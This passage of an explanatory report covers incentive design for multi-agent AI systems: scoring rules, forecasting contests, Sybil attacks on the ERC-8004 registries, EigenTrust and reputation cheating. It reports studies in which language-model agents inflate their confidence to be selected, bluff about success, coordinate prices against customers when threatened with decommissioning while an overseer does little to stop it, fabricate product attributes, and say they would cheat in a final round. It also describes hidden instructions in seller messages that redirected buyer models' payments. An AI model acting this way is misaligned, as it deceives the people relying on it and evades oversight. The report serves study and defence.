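The agent cannot affect the part of its new weight that depends on the other agents. Each unit of its own loss lowers that weight by rate × *w* × (1 − *w*), whether or not the event happens. The agent therefore maximizes its expected weight by minimizing its expected loss, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting its belief. Multiplicative weights lacks this property because how much a good score raises an agent's weight depends on how badly the others do.

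With this update and a rate of 0.5, the tenth agent in the example expects a weight of 11.1% if it reports honestly, 10.8% if it reports 0.76, and 10.0% if it claims certainty.

With *N* agents, *T* tasks and a rate of √(ln *N* / *T*), the regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*). For 10 agents and 1,000 tasks, the limit is 96 units of loss, compared with 34 for multiplicative weights. Both limits grow at the same rate as tasks or agents are added, so exact honesty weakens the guarantee by a constant factor of about 2.8.

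Freeman and colleagues also tested the update on forecasts of 267 American football games by people who had predicted every game of the season. Its regret was almost identical to that of multiplicative weights with the factor 1 − rate × loss. The exponential version of multiplicative weights did better than both. All the methods received the same forecasts, so the test could not show whether an honest rule would have led people to make better forecasts.

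### When only the chosen agent is graded

If the orchestrator grades only the agent it chose, it can estimate losses as described earlier, by dividing that agent's loss by its chance of selection. These estimates can be large enough to push a weight below zero under the weighted-score update. Freeman and colleagues prevent this by choosing an agent at random on a small share of tasks. Agents still do best by reporting honestly, but the limit on regret now grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. When the number of tasks increases a thousandfold, the limit on regret per task falls to a tenth rather than about a thirtieth.

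Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta proved in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (April 2024) that this algorithm cannot do better in the worst case, whatever its settings. Exact honesty seemed to require the extra regret.

A month later, Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, showed that the price belonged to the algorithm. They brought its regret down to about √(*NT* ln *N*), the same rate as the method without an honesty guarantee, by multiplying each loss by

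1 − rate / chance of selection

before estimating. This small discount for rarely chosen agents offsets an error that builds up when the estimates are large. It does not depend on the agent's report, so the update stays linear and honesty is still optimal. Zimmert and Marinov also devised a rule that does not divide by the chance of selection at all. Exact honesty therefore need not slow learning much, as long as agents look only one task ahead.

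### Contests with one winner

Many organizations rank forecasters and reward only the best, which gives agents that are behind a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. Suppose two agents are on the last question of a contest, and one trails by 0.10 in total Brier score. Both believe that a patch has a 0.6 chance of passing. If both report 0.6, they get the same score and the trailing agent loses. If the trailing agent instead reports 0.8 and the patch passes, it scores 0.04 against the leader's 0.16, gains 0.12 and wins. Exaggerating raises its chance of winning from zero to 60%, although its expected Brier score on the question worsens from 0.24 to 0.28.

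The leader has the opposite motive. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a tournament in which a forecaster who was ahead with a few games left submitted much more cautious probabilities than they had calculated.

The best forecaster in a contest can be guaranteed to lose. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of three forecasts, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, for an event with a true chance of 0.5. One of the two extreme forecasts wins whether or not the event happens.

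In 2017, Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, hosted a contest to predict college basketball games. The winner built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A system that assigns work only to its ten best agents gives those near tenth place the same motive to report whatever is most likely to put them in the top ten.

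In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best for every agent only if it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, a contest has finitely many possible results, but an agent can make infinitely many reports. Some reports must therefore lead to the same result, and an agent whose honest report is among them has no reason to prefer it.

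Their solution is a lottery. With *n* agents and one question, each agent's chance of winning the prize is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The chances add up to 1, and each is a linear function of the agent's own score. With several questions, the contest averages the chances. In the two-agent example, the last question gives the trailing agent a 50% chance if it is honest and 48% if it reports 0.8. Its earlier results enter the average separately, so being behind no longer gives it a reason to gamble.

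The drawback is that the best agent often loses. In a group of *n* agents, no agent's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so a perfect forecaster competing against 99 that are always completely wrong wins only 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to the agent that wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best agent almost always wins the prize.

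Having enough questions can mean having a very large number of them. The table uses the limits that Frongillo and colleagues proved to show how many questions are enough to pick, with 95% probability, an agent whose average Brier score is expected to be within 0.1 of the best.

| Number of agents | Highest score wins, if all are honest | One lottery per question | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
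| 10 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 440,000 | 170,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 million | 210,000 |

In the last column, the orchestrator draws the winner at random in proportion to the multiplicative weights, with a rate so low that no agent should exaggerate by more than 0.01. This method gives up exact honesty but needs far fewer questions than the lotteries when there are many agents. These guarantees cover the worst case, so far fewer questions may be enough in practice. But the Kaggle contest, with 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions, had enough only for the guarantee that assumes honest agents.

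*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* cites a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. The average forecast tends to be too cautious when group members hold different pieces of evidence, and exaggeration can offset this. An orchestrator could get the same effect more reliably by collecting honest forecasts and making their average more extreme.

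### Agents that plan ahead

The weighted-score update makes honesty optimal only for an agent that cares solely about its weight on the next task. An agent's weight after two tasks depends partly on the square of its weight after one, so the relationship is not linear. In Freeman and colleagues' examples, an agent that planned ahead could gain only a negligible amount by misreporting.

Frongillo and colleagues showed that multiplicative weights also keeps such agents nearly honest. Their limit on how much an agent exaggerates holds for any mix of future tasks on which the agent wants to be selected. With a suitable learning rate, the group's regret still grows with √*T*, even when measured against what the best agent believed rather than what it reported.

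Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, were the first to achieve exact honesty for agents that plan ahead while keeping regret low. Their method turns the lottery into a penalty. For each past task, the orchestrator draws one agent at random and gives it a penalty point with probability

½ + loss / 4

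The orchestrator then follows the agent with the fewest penalty points. It repeats all the draws before the next task, because the proof that agents report honestly requires this. Penalties work better than prizes here because the leading agent can lose its place only when it is drawn itself, which is rare, so the orchestrator switches agents less often.

Regret grows with √(*TN*) × log *T*, compared with √(*T* ln *N*) for multiplicative weights with honest agents. Ignoring constants and the log *T* factor, the method's regret is about twice as high for 10 agents and nearly five times as high for 100. The method uses only one agent's loss per task, so it learns more slowly in large groups. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly honest method must have about this much regret, but they have not proved it. When only the chosen agent is graded, regret under their approach again grows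 with *T*^(2/3).

The guarantee also requires each agent to believe that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose an agent thinks that a rival who fails on the first question will keep failing. The agent can overtake this rival only if the rival fails on that question, so its best answer there is the one that would score highest if the rival is wrong. Forecasts about the same election or economy are often related in this way.

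### Do language models behave like strategic experts?

Recent tests show that language models inflate their confidence when told that doing so benefits them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, running on Qwen and DeepSeek models, that competed for two places in a group decision. The study fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs.

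When agents were rewarded only for being selected, they reported confidence 0.218 higher than under neutral instructions, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The score cannot remove the incentive to exaggerate near a cutoff, because an agent that exaggerates by *d* loses only *d*² in expected score. If selection is worth 0.04 points, an agent gains from any exaggeration of less than 0.2 that gets it selected.

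Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies that charge agents what selection is worth to them and then reward them by their Brier score. One of them also charges an agent for the value lost when it displaces others. When agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, their reports differed from their initial beliefs by an average of 0.325 with the Brier score alone, 0.007 with the simpler remedy and 0.014 with the other. Both remedies require the orchestrator to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. That is feasible for points in a prompt but hard on a marketplace, where selection may bring an agent's owner future customers.

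*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Only the risk to its reputation discourages it from bluffing. In theory, such an agent will not always be honest. If users believed it was always honest, they would attribute its failures to bad luck, and it could bluff without harming its reputation.

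The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so it had no reason to be mistaken about its ability. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent with a secure reputation, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it and how well its reputation would survive. Even so, Arghal and colleagues calculated that its reports eliminated 68% of the value users could have gained by delegating. Most of this loss came from missing information, which users could not recover even if they knew that the model bluffed.

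Both studies explained the payoffs to the models, so the results show that models can act like strategic experts, but not that an agent working on an ordinary task will look for ways to gain weight. Neither study used multiplicative weights or the weighted-score update, so the results also do not show whether models would find the small gains in the ten-agent example. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), on combining models' answers, assumes that models have no incentive to give wrong answers on purpose. This is a reasonable starting point when one developer runs all the agents and does not tell them about the weights or train them to gain weight.

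On a marketplace, an owner could instead train an agent to maximize its expected rank or future weight, much as the Kaggle winner optimized an entry. The agent would then exaggerate without any plan of its own. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) shows that the choice of reward matters in training. It trained forecasting models with five proper scoring rules, using the same data and training method for each. Honesty was the best policy under all five rules, yet models with similar overall scores differed in their estimated bias and noise. The study did not reward rank or weight, so it does not show how far such training would distort forecasts.

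Choosing agents by their scores can favor overconfident ones, even if neither the agents nor their owners intend it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a set of questions that all depend on the 2024 US presidential election. A careful forecaster allows for both results, while one that treats a single result as certain scores very well if it guesses right. If an orchestrator tests many models, the top scorer is likely to be one that made a lucky bet. Scoring rules that reward honesty do not prevent this, because every agent may already be reporting what it believes. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster if all the questions share one outcome, however many there are, so the orchestrator needs questions that depend on different events.

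## Can colluding agents and fake identities capture the weights?

An owner on an open marketplace can run many agents and pose as their customers. One example already in use is ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents and posting feedback on them. Its records are stored on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read, so researchers can look for fakes.

### ERC-8004 and its three registries

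De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard to help agents with different owners find and assess one another without prior trust. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and has three parts:

- The **Identity Registry** gives each agent a permanent number and links it to a file that describes its services.
- The **Reputation Registry** stores customers' feedback.
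- The **Validation Registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that reruns the job and loses a stake if it misreports the result.

A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required an agent to authorise each customer who wanted to leave feedback. It warned that Sybil identities could still inflate the reputation of fake agents, since a dishonest owner can authorise its own fake customers. The draft left others to build systems for rating the reviewers. The live version dropped the authorisation requirement, so any account can rate any agent except those it owns or operates.

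### What the feedback records contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records, but no working Validation Registry.

A new blockchain account needs money for transaction fees. To detect Sybil identities, they therefore traced each reviewer back to the account that first funded it and flagged reviewers with a common source.

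| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A common source of funds does not prove that one party controls the accounts, since two strangers could have withdrawn their first funds from the same exchange. But the accounts within the largest flagged groups also behaved alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70.

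The method can also miss coordinated reviewers, because it ignores funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain. In a separate check on Base, Xiong and colleagues found an operator that used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

The flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain, counting only agents that still had some feedback after the removal.

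Very little of the feedback came with evidence of a real job. On each chain, at least 98.7% of feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never used the payment method that customers normally use for these agents.

Posting a record typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. One record can ruin a reputation, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a score can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

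Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but would not stop an owner from adding perfect ratings. To raise an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a threshold *t*, the owner needs

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one.

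There was also little money to steal, since agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70 each. That is still 259 times the cost of a fake review, but the study did not measure whether anyone lost money because of one. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of Ethereum data up to June 2026, found that about 95% of agents had no feedback from any customer and that agents rarely rated one another. The registry filled with suspect feedback before it had much real business, and a busier market might have more honest reviews to dilute the fakes.

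Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Use a median or trimmed average, with a fixed scale for each kind of rating and a limit on each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require proof of a payment or a completed task, or at least show how many reviews have it.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at risk rises, through stakes or by giving more weight to larger purchases.
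- Group accounts by their source of funds, cap each group's influence, and bar owners from rating their own agents through any account in their group.

They did not test these changes against attackers, who could respond by funding each account from a different source.

### Why fake identities are hard to rule out

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked how a computer can tell whether two strangers on a network are different parties if no trusted authority vouches for them. The only direct test is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can take them one after another and create as many identities as it likes.

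Having existing members vouch for new ones does not keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that a system without a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources and the whole system tests them at the same time. Neither condition is realistic on a large network. AI agents make such tests even less useful, because one owner can rent enough computing power to run a thousand copies of a model.

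Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation rule can make fake identities worthless. A rule is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which agents gave them. An attacker can defeat such a rule by copying the whole network, with a fake agent for every real one and a fake rating for every real rating. The copy of the best agent then gets the same score as the original. ERC-8004's average over all reviewers is a symmetric rule.

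Some asymmetric rules can resist Sybil identities by measuring trust from one agent's point of view. Suppose a buyer relies on three agents it knows, which will risk at most $50 in total on an attacker's identities. The attacker can create a thousand more identities that praise one another, but the buyer's trust in the whole group stays at $50. *AgentValve* (2026) applies this idea to payments between AI agents. But a good agent gets no trust from a buyer if nobody in the buyer's network has used it.

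*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. The worst-case damage per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and does not depend on how many users there are.

### EigenTrust and its trusted starting points

EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves well rated. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users spread fake files. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences minus its bad ones, ignoring any agent with a negative balance. The system then updates every agent's score repeatedly until the scores settle:

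new score = (1 − *a*) × trust received from others + *a* × starting trust

The trust an agent receives from each rater is the rater's own score times the share of trust that the rater gives the agent. Only agents that the operator has chosen in advance as trustworthy receive starting trust.

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, only A is trusted in advance, and *a* is 0.2. A has had more good experiences with B than with C, so it gives B three quarters of its trust and C one quarter. The table shows the final scores if B and C honestly give all their trust to A, and if they collude and give it all to each other.

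| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C trust only A | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| B and C trust only each other | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Same, but A trusts neither of them | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

C more than triples its score by colluding. Without the starting trust, B and C would end up with all the trust, because A passes trust to them and never gets any back. The starting trust guarantees A a score of at least 0.20. It also drives the scores of B and C to zero once A stops trusting them, because they then shrink by a fifth in every round.

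Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential and suggest choosing a very small number, such as the network's designers. In their simulations, EigenTrust held fake downloads to about 10% when malicious users made up as much as 70% of the network but did not coordinate their attack. About 5% of downloads were bad even without malicious users, because honest users made mistakes.

Traupman (2007) found in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that EigenTrust was still vulnerable to fake accounts. In simulated markets, an attacker who exchanged good ratings with 50 fake accounts more than doubled its own score. Fake accounts were about nine times as reputable when a pre-trusted member created them, so a corrupt member of that group could do particular damage. EigenTrust scores also rise with the number of good transactions, which favours experienced agents over more reliable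 ones with less experience.

Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases combines EigenTrust with the Beta score. In a simulation with 100 agents, reputation weighting made accepted contributions 3.2 percentage points more likely to be good under moderate adversity and 6.9 points under stress. Keeping votes secret until everyone had voted had a larger effect, over 8 points in both cases. Secret voting prevents agents from copying earlier votes, but not from agreeing on their votes in advance. Johnson left a full analysis of attacks to later work.

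### When a new name costs nothing

An agent can also escape a bad record by registering under a new name. An agent with 5 good results and 20 bad ones has a Beta score of 6/27, or 0.22, while a new name starts at 0.5. In TruthMarketTwin, most sellers said they would abandon a bad reputation this way.

The obvious remedy is to start newcomers with a low score. Suppose the system adds one good and nine bad results to each record instead of one of each, so a new agent starts at 0.1. An agent with the bad record above would then score 6/35, or 0.17, and would lower its score by starting again. But an honest newcomer would need 80 successes in a row to reach 0.9, compared with 8 under the usual formula.

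Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that poor treatment of newcomers is hard to avoid. They studied a game in which players meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Players can sustain cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. They proved that, with many players, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation.

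An entry fee would let a marketplace trust newcomers sooner. If an agent can make $50 from fraud before its name becomes worthless, a fee above $50 makes repeated fraud unprofitable. But the fee would also keep out honest owners who expect to earn less than the fee.

Another possibility is to give each owner one identity that it cannot replace. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, considers a similar idea for online communities, where users have verified identities but do not have to reveal their names to each other.

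Some systems give newcomers a chance to prove themselves. EigenTrust, for instance, reserves a 10% chance of selection for users with no reputation. They share this 10%, so an attacker can take most of it by registering many names. If each new name got its own minimum vote, the attacker could gain even more. With a minimum weight of 0.05, 20 fake newcomers would have as much influence as one agent with a weight of 1. Johnson's protocol therefore also doesn't let newcomers review others' work.

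### How two honest scores become one better score

Agents can collude without fake names or false reviews. Suppose one agent believes an event has a 0.6 chance and another believes 0.8. The table shows their combined Brier score when each reports its own belief and when both report 0.7.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports (0.6 and 0.8) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
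| Both report 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

They improve their total by 0.02 whatever the outcome. The gain per agent, 0.01, equals the diversity of their forecasts in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. Agents that disagree more can gain more. If their beliefs are 0.1 and 0.9, both reporting 0.5 improves their total by 0.32.

If the agents have the same owner, that owner cares only about their total score. Agents with different owners would need to compensate each other, because each expects a worse score when it reports something other than what it believes.

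The average of the two reports is still 0.7, so an orchestrator that weights them equally gets the same forecast as before. But collusion distorts the agents' track records. If the true chance is 0.8, the better agent's expected score is 0.16 when both are honest, and the worse agent's is 0.20. When they collude, both have an expected score of 0.17, so the orchestrator can no longer tell which is better. The colluding agents also gain weight at the expense of honest agents outside the group.

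A rule is group incentive-compatible if no group of agents can gain by misreporting together. The Brier score rewards each agent for honesty but is not group incentive-compatible. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, the source of the wagering rule described earlier, shows that other strictly proper scores aren't either.

When two agents disagree in a wager, a third can profit from the disagreement without their knowing. Suppose the two honestly report probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the third reports 0.7, and all three wager the same amount under the weighted-score rule. The third agent wins about 0.7% of its wager whether or not the event happens, even if it knows nothing about the event. Chen, Devanur and colleagues described this risk-free profit, known as arbitrage, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) and designed wagering rules that prevent it.

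Neyman and Roughgarden's *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2022) presents scoring rules that solve this problem for groups of forecasters. Under these rules, a group's total reward depends only on the average of its reports, so the two agents in the example would gain nothing by both reporting 0.7. Any change to that average makes the group worse off under at least one outcome.

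### Do language models collude or fall for false credentials?

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether language models would collude on prices. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit but did not suggest collusion. The table shows the average price when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1.

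| Condition | Average price |
|---|---|
| Sellers cannot send one another messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer watching for collusion | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

Sellers tried to coordinate more often when they could exchange messages, according to a model that graded their reasoning. The effect of messages on the average price is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap. Pressure had a much clearer effect. The pressure was a warning that the company would decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins. The overseer could restrict the sellers' messages to five characters if it detected collusion, but this did little to lower prices when sellers were under pressure.

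Higher prices did not clearly bring higher profits, since buyers could refuse to trade. The experiment shows that models may coordinate against customers without being told to. It had no reputation scores, so it does not show that they would inflate one another's ratings.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents, tested whether dishonest businesses can manipulate buyers. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, and others hid instructions to the buyer's model in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to businesses with false credentials or reviews. Hidden instructions were more effective, causing these two models and GPT-4o to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Even a reliable reputation system is therefore of little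 use if a seller can persuade the buyer's agent to ignore it.

### Which defence works against which attack

Marketplaces can verify who owns each account, require proof of purchase for reviews and cap each owner's total influence. Each defence works against different attacks.

| Attack | Verified owners | Proof of purchase | Cap per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner reviews its agents under many names | Links the names | Makes each review cost more | Limits their combined influence once the names are linked |
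| One owner buys from its own agents | Exposes it if buyers are also verified | Does not help | Limits the benefit |
| An agent drops a bad record | Lets the record follow the owner | Does not help | Does not help |
| Different owners trade good reviews | Does not help | Makes each review cost more | Limits each owner's contribution |
| Agents coordinate their forecasts | Reveals any shared owner | Does not help | Limits the weight one owner can gain |
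| A seller invents credentials | Helps only if someone checks the credentials too | Does not help | Does not help |

Verifying who owns each agent helps against more attacks than any other defense, and a cap per owner depends on it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends linking an agent's identity to its operator, model version, payment account and past behaviour. These links would also show when an owner has changed the model behind an existing name. But someone has to verify owners, and a determined owner could still set up several companies.

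Proof of purchase works mainly by raising the cost of a fake review. An owner who buys from their own agent gets the price back and loses only the marketplace's fee. With a 5% fee on a $10 job, a fake review costs $0.50, nearly 200 times the cost of posting one on Base. That would deter an owner who hopes to win a few small jobs, but not one competing for a $10,000 contract. Giving more weight to reviews of larger purchases would make influence even more expensive.

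Suppose an agent has 40 honest reviews averaging 60, and its owner adds 400 perfect ones. The average rises to 96. If all the owner's reviews together count as one review, the average rises only to 61. MiniRep's cap on clone groups is similar but groups agents by model instead of by owner.

If ten different owners each add one perfect review as a favour, the average rises to 68, and neither verification nor the cap removes those reviews. A buyer can protect itself by relying more on its own experience and on agents that have served it well, but it then overlooks good agents that neither it nor they have used.

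## Does good behaviour last when betrayal pays?

A record with no fake reviews can still mislead, because an agent that earned its reputation honestly may gain more by cheating on the next job than by keeping that reputation. Whether it stays honest depends largely on how much future work it would lose by cheating.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Suppose an agent earns a profit of 1 on each task. On the current task it could instead take 30 by cheating the client, but nobody would hire it again. If another task follows each one with probability *d*, the agent can expect

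1 / (1 − *d*)

tasks in total, counting the current one. Honesty pays if this number is at least 30, so the chance of another task has to be at least 29/30, or about 97%. The agent's past tasks do not enter the calculation. A thousand honest jobs give it a reason to stay honest only if they bring in more work.

Higher stakes don't make betrayal more tempting if fees rise in proportion. An agent that earns 10 per task and could take 300 by cheating still needs to expect 30 more tasks to stay honest. Betrayal becomes more tempting when a single job has unusually high stakes. If an agent that usually earns 1 per task gets a job on which it could take 300, it needs to expect 300 more ordinary tasks to stay honest.

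Slow feedback lets an agent cheat repeatedly. If clients only find out after five tasks, the agent can take 30 tasks' income on each, so it needs to expect about 150 tasks for honesty to pay. If it can also return under a new name and loses only 10 tasks' income by starting again, cheating for 30 tasks' income pays however much work lies ahead.

Good behaviour is even harder to sustain when the number of tasks is known. An agent with 20 tasks left does best by completing 19 honestly and cheating on the last, for a total of 49. Clients who foresee this will not trust it with the last task. The agent then has nothing to lose by cheating on the 19th, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier task, back to the first.

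Owners may also be able to sell a name with a good record, which gives a departing owner a reason to stay honest. With five tasks left, cheating earns 30, but staying honest earns 45 if a clean name sells for 40. The buyer may still cheat, however. An honest buyer who expects 40 tasks will pay up to 40 for the name. A cheat will pay only up to 30, but if feedback takes five tasks to arrive, a cheat will pay up to about 150 and outbid the honest buyer.

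People follow this logic only partly. According to *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, cooperation in repeated games often collapses near the end rather than at the start. Hiding when the game ends seems to help language models keep cooperating. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the two-player prisoner's dilemma without being told when the game would end, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round.

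Models also respond differently when a game is likely to end sooner. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that a game would end after each round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%, which cut the expected number of rounds from 10 to 4 and then to 1.3. Google's Gemini became less forgiving and finally cheated every time. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10% and 25%. The calculation may therefore fit an agent's owner, who keeps the money, better than it fits the agent.

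### eBay sellers before they leave

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) studied the feedback histories of 819 eBay sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies. In January 2004, they checked which sellers had left. Departing sellers received 4.38% negative or neutral ratings in their last 25 sales, compared with 1.61% over their whole histories. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negative ratings in the last 25 sales.

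Some of these sellers may have planned to cheat and leave. Others may have run into trouble that spoiled their service and then closed their business. More than 95% of the departing sellers' final ratings were still positive, so most did not use their last sales to cheat as many buyers as possible. But the figures leave out sellers whose accounts no longer existed, and these may include some of the worst cases.

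The same study suggests that a record can lose its influence on a seller's behaviour long before the seller leaves the market. A seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of about 7% into a decline of about 7%. In the version Cabral and Hortaçsu published in 2010, sales went from 5% growth to an 8% decline. Later negative ratings affected sales much less and came sooner. Sellers averaged 241 sales before their first negative rating, but only 189 more before their second.

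Cabral and Hortaçsu found no sign that buyers had become more critical, and concluded that sellers were making less effort. In their model, a seller works hard to protect a perfect record and has much less reason to do so once that record is lost. Giving old failures less weight over time could restore some of that incentive.

### Cheating strategies against reputation systems

Designers often test reputation systems on sellers that cheat at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) also tested sellers that cheat strategically. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers, with a third of the sellers honest, a third cheating at random and a third cheating strategically. Buyers learned 14 days after paying whether a seller had cheated them.

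An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit. A cheat shipped nothing and kept the full price, so full-time cheating was more profitable than honesty if it brought in more than a quarter of an honest seller's sales. The table gives the cheats' profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

| Reputation system | Random cheating | Slow feedback | Value imbalance | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
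| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 146 | 5,573 |
| Beta score | 63 | 59 | 126 | 229 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 225 | 310 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 200 | 263 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 35 | 292 |

Random cheats sold honestly half the time and earned less than honest sellers under every system except Tran and Cohen's, in which buyers rely only on their own experience. The "slow feedback" sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The Beta score worked well against them, apparently because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. "Re-entry" sellers always cheated and kept changing accounts, which beat every system.

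"Value imbalance" sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. This strategy beat four of the five systems. Verifying owners would not stop it, because it needs no new names. The tested version of the Beta score counted every sale equally. Giving large sales more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail allow, would make the strategy less profitable.

Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because it ties the size of a sale to earned trust. A seller needs enough trust units to cover each sale, and the market operator holds them until the buyer reports back. Honest sellers then get back more units than they put up, and cheats lose theirs. But every new account starts with some units, so a cheat can use them up and then open another account.

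When cheats ran several strategies at once through separate accounts, they earned between 2.9 and 68 times as much as honest sellers. Accounts in this market were free and a third of the sellers were strategic cheats, so cheats should gain less on a real platform with verified owners. But the simulated buyers all gave honest feedback, which real buyers do not.

One remedy is to make trust harder to regain each time an agent loses it. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that agents can exploit four common trust models forever by alternating between good and bad behaviour. No fixed cycle let them keep exploiting a model that required more good behaviour after each lapse. This remedy does not deter an agent that plans to betray once and leave. When Lei and colleagues asked AI sellers about the final round, every one said it would do this.

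### CARP and the price of lying

A platform often cannot tell whether a seller's claims are true and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty called CARP for this situation and tested it on AI merchants that write their own product listings.

The merchants ran on four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Under competitive pressure, they fabricated product attributes at rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to list only genuine ones. However, the instructions conflicted. One version also made beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers.

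CARP lowers a merchant's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, by

*c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

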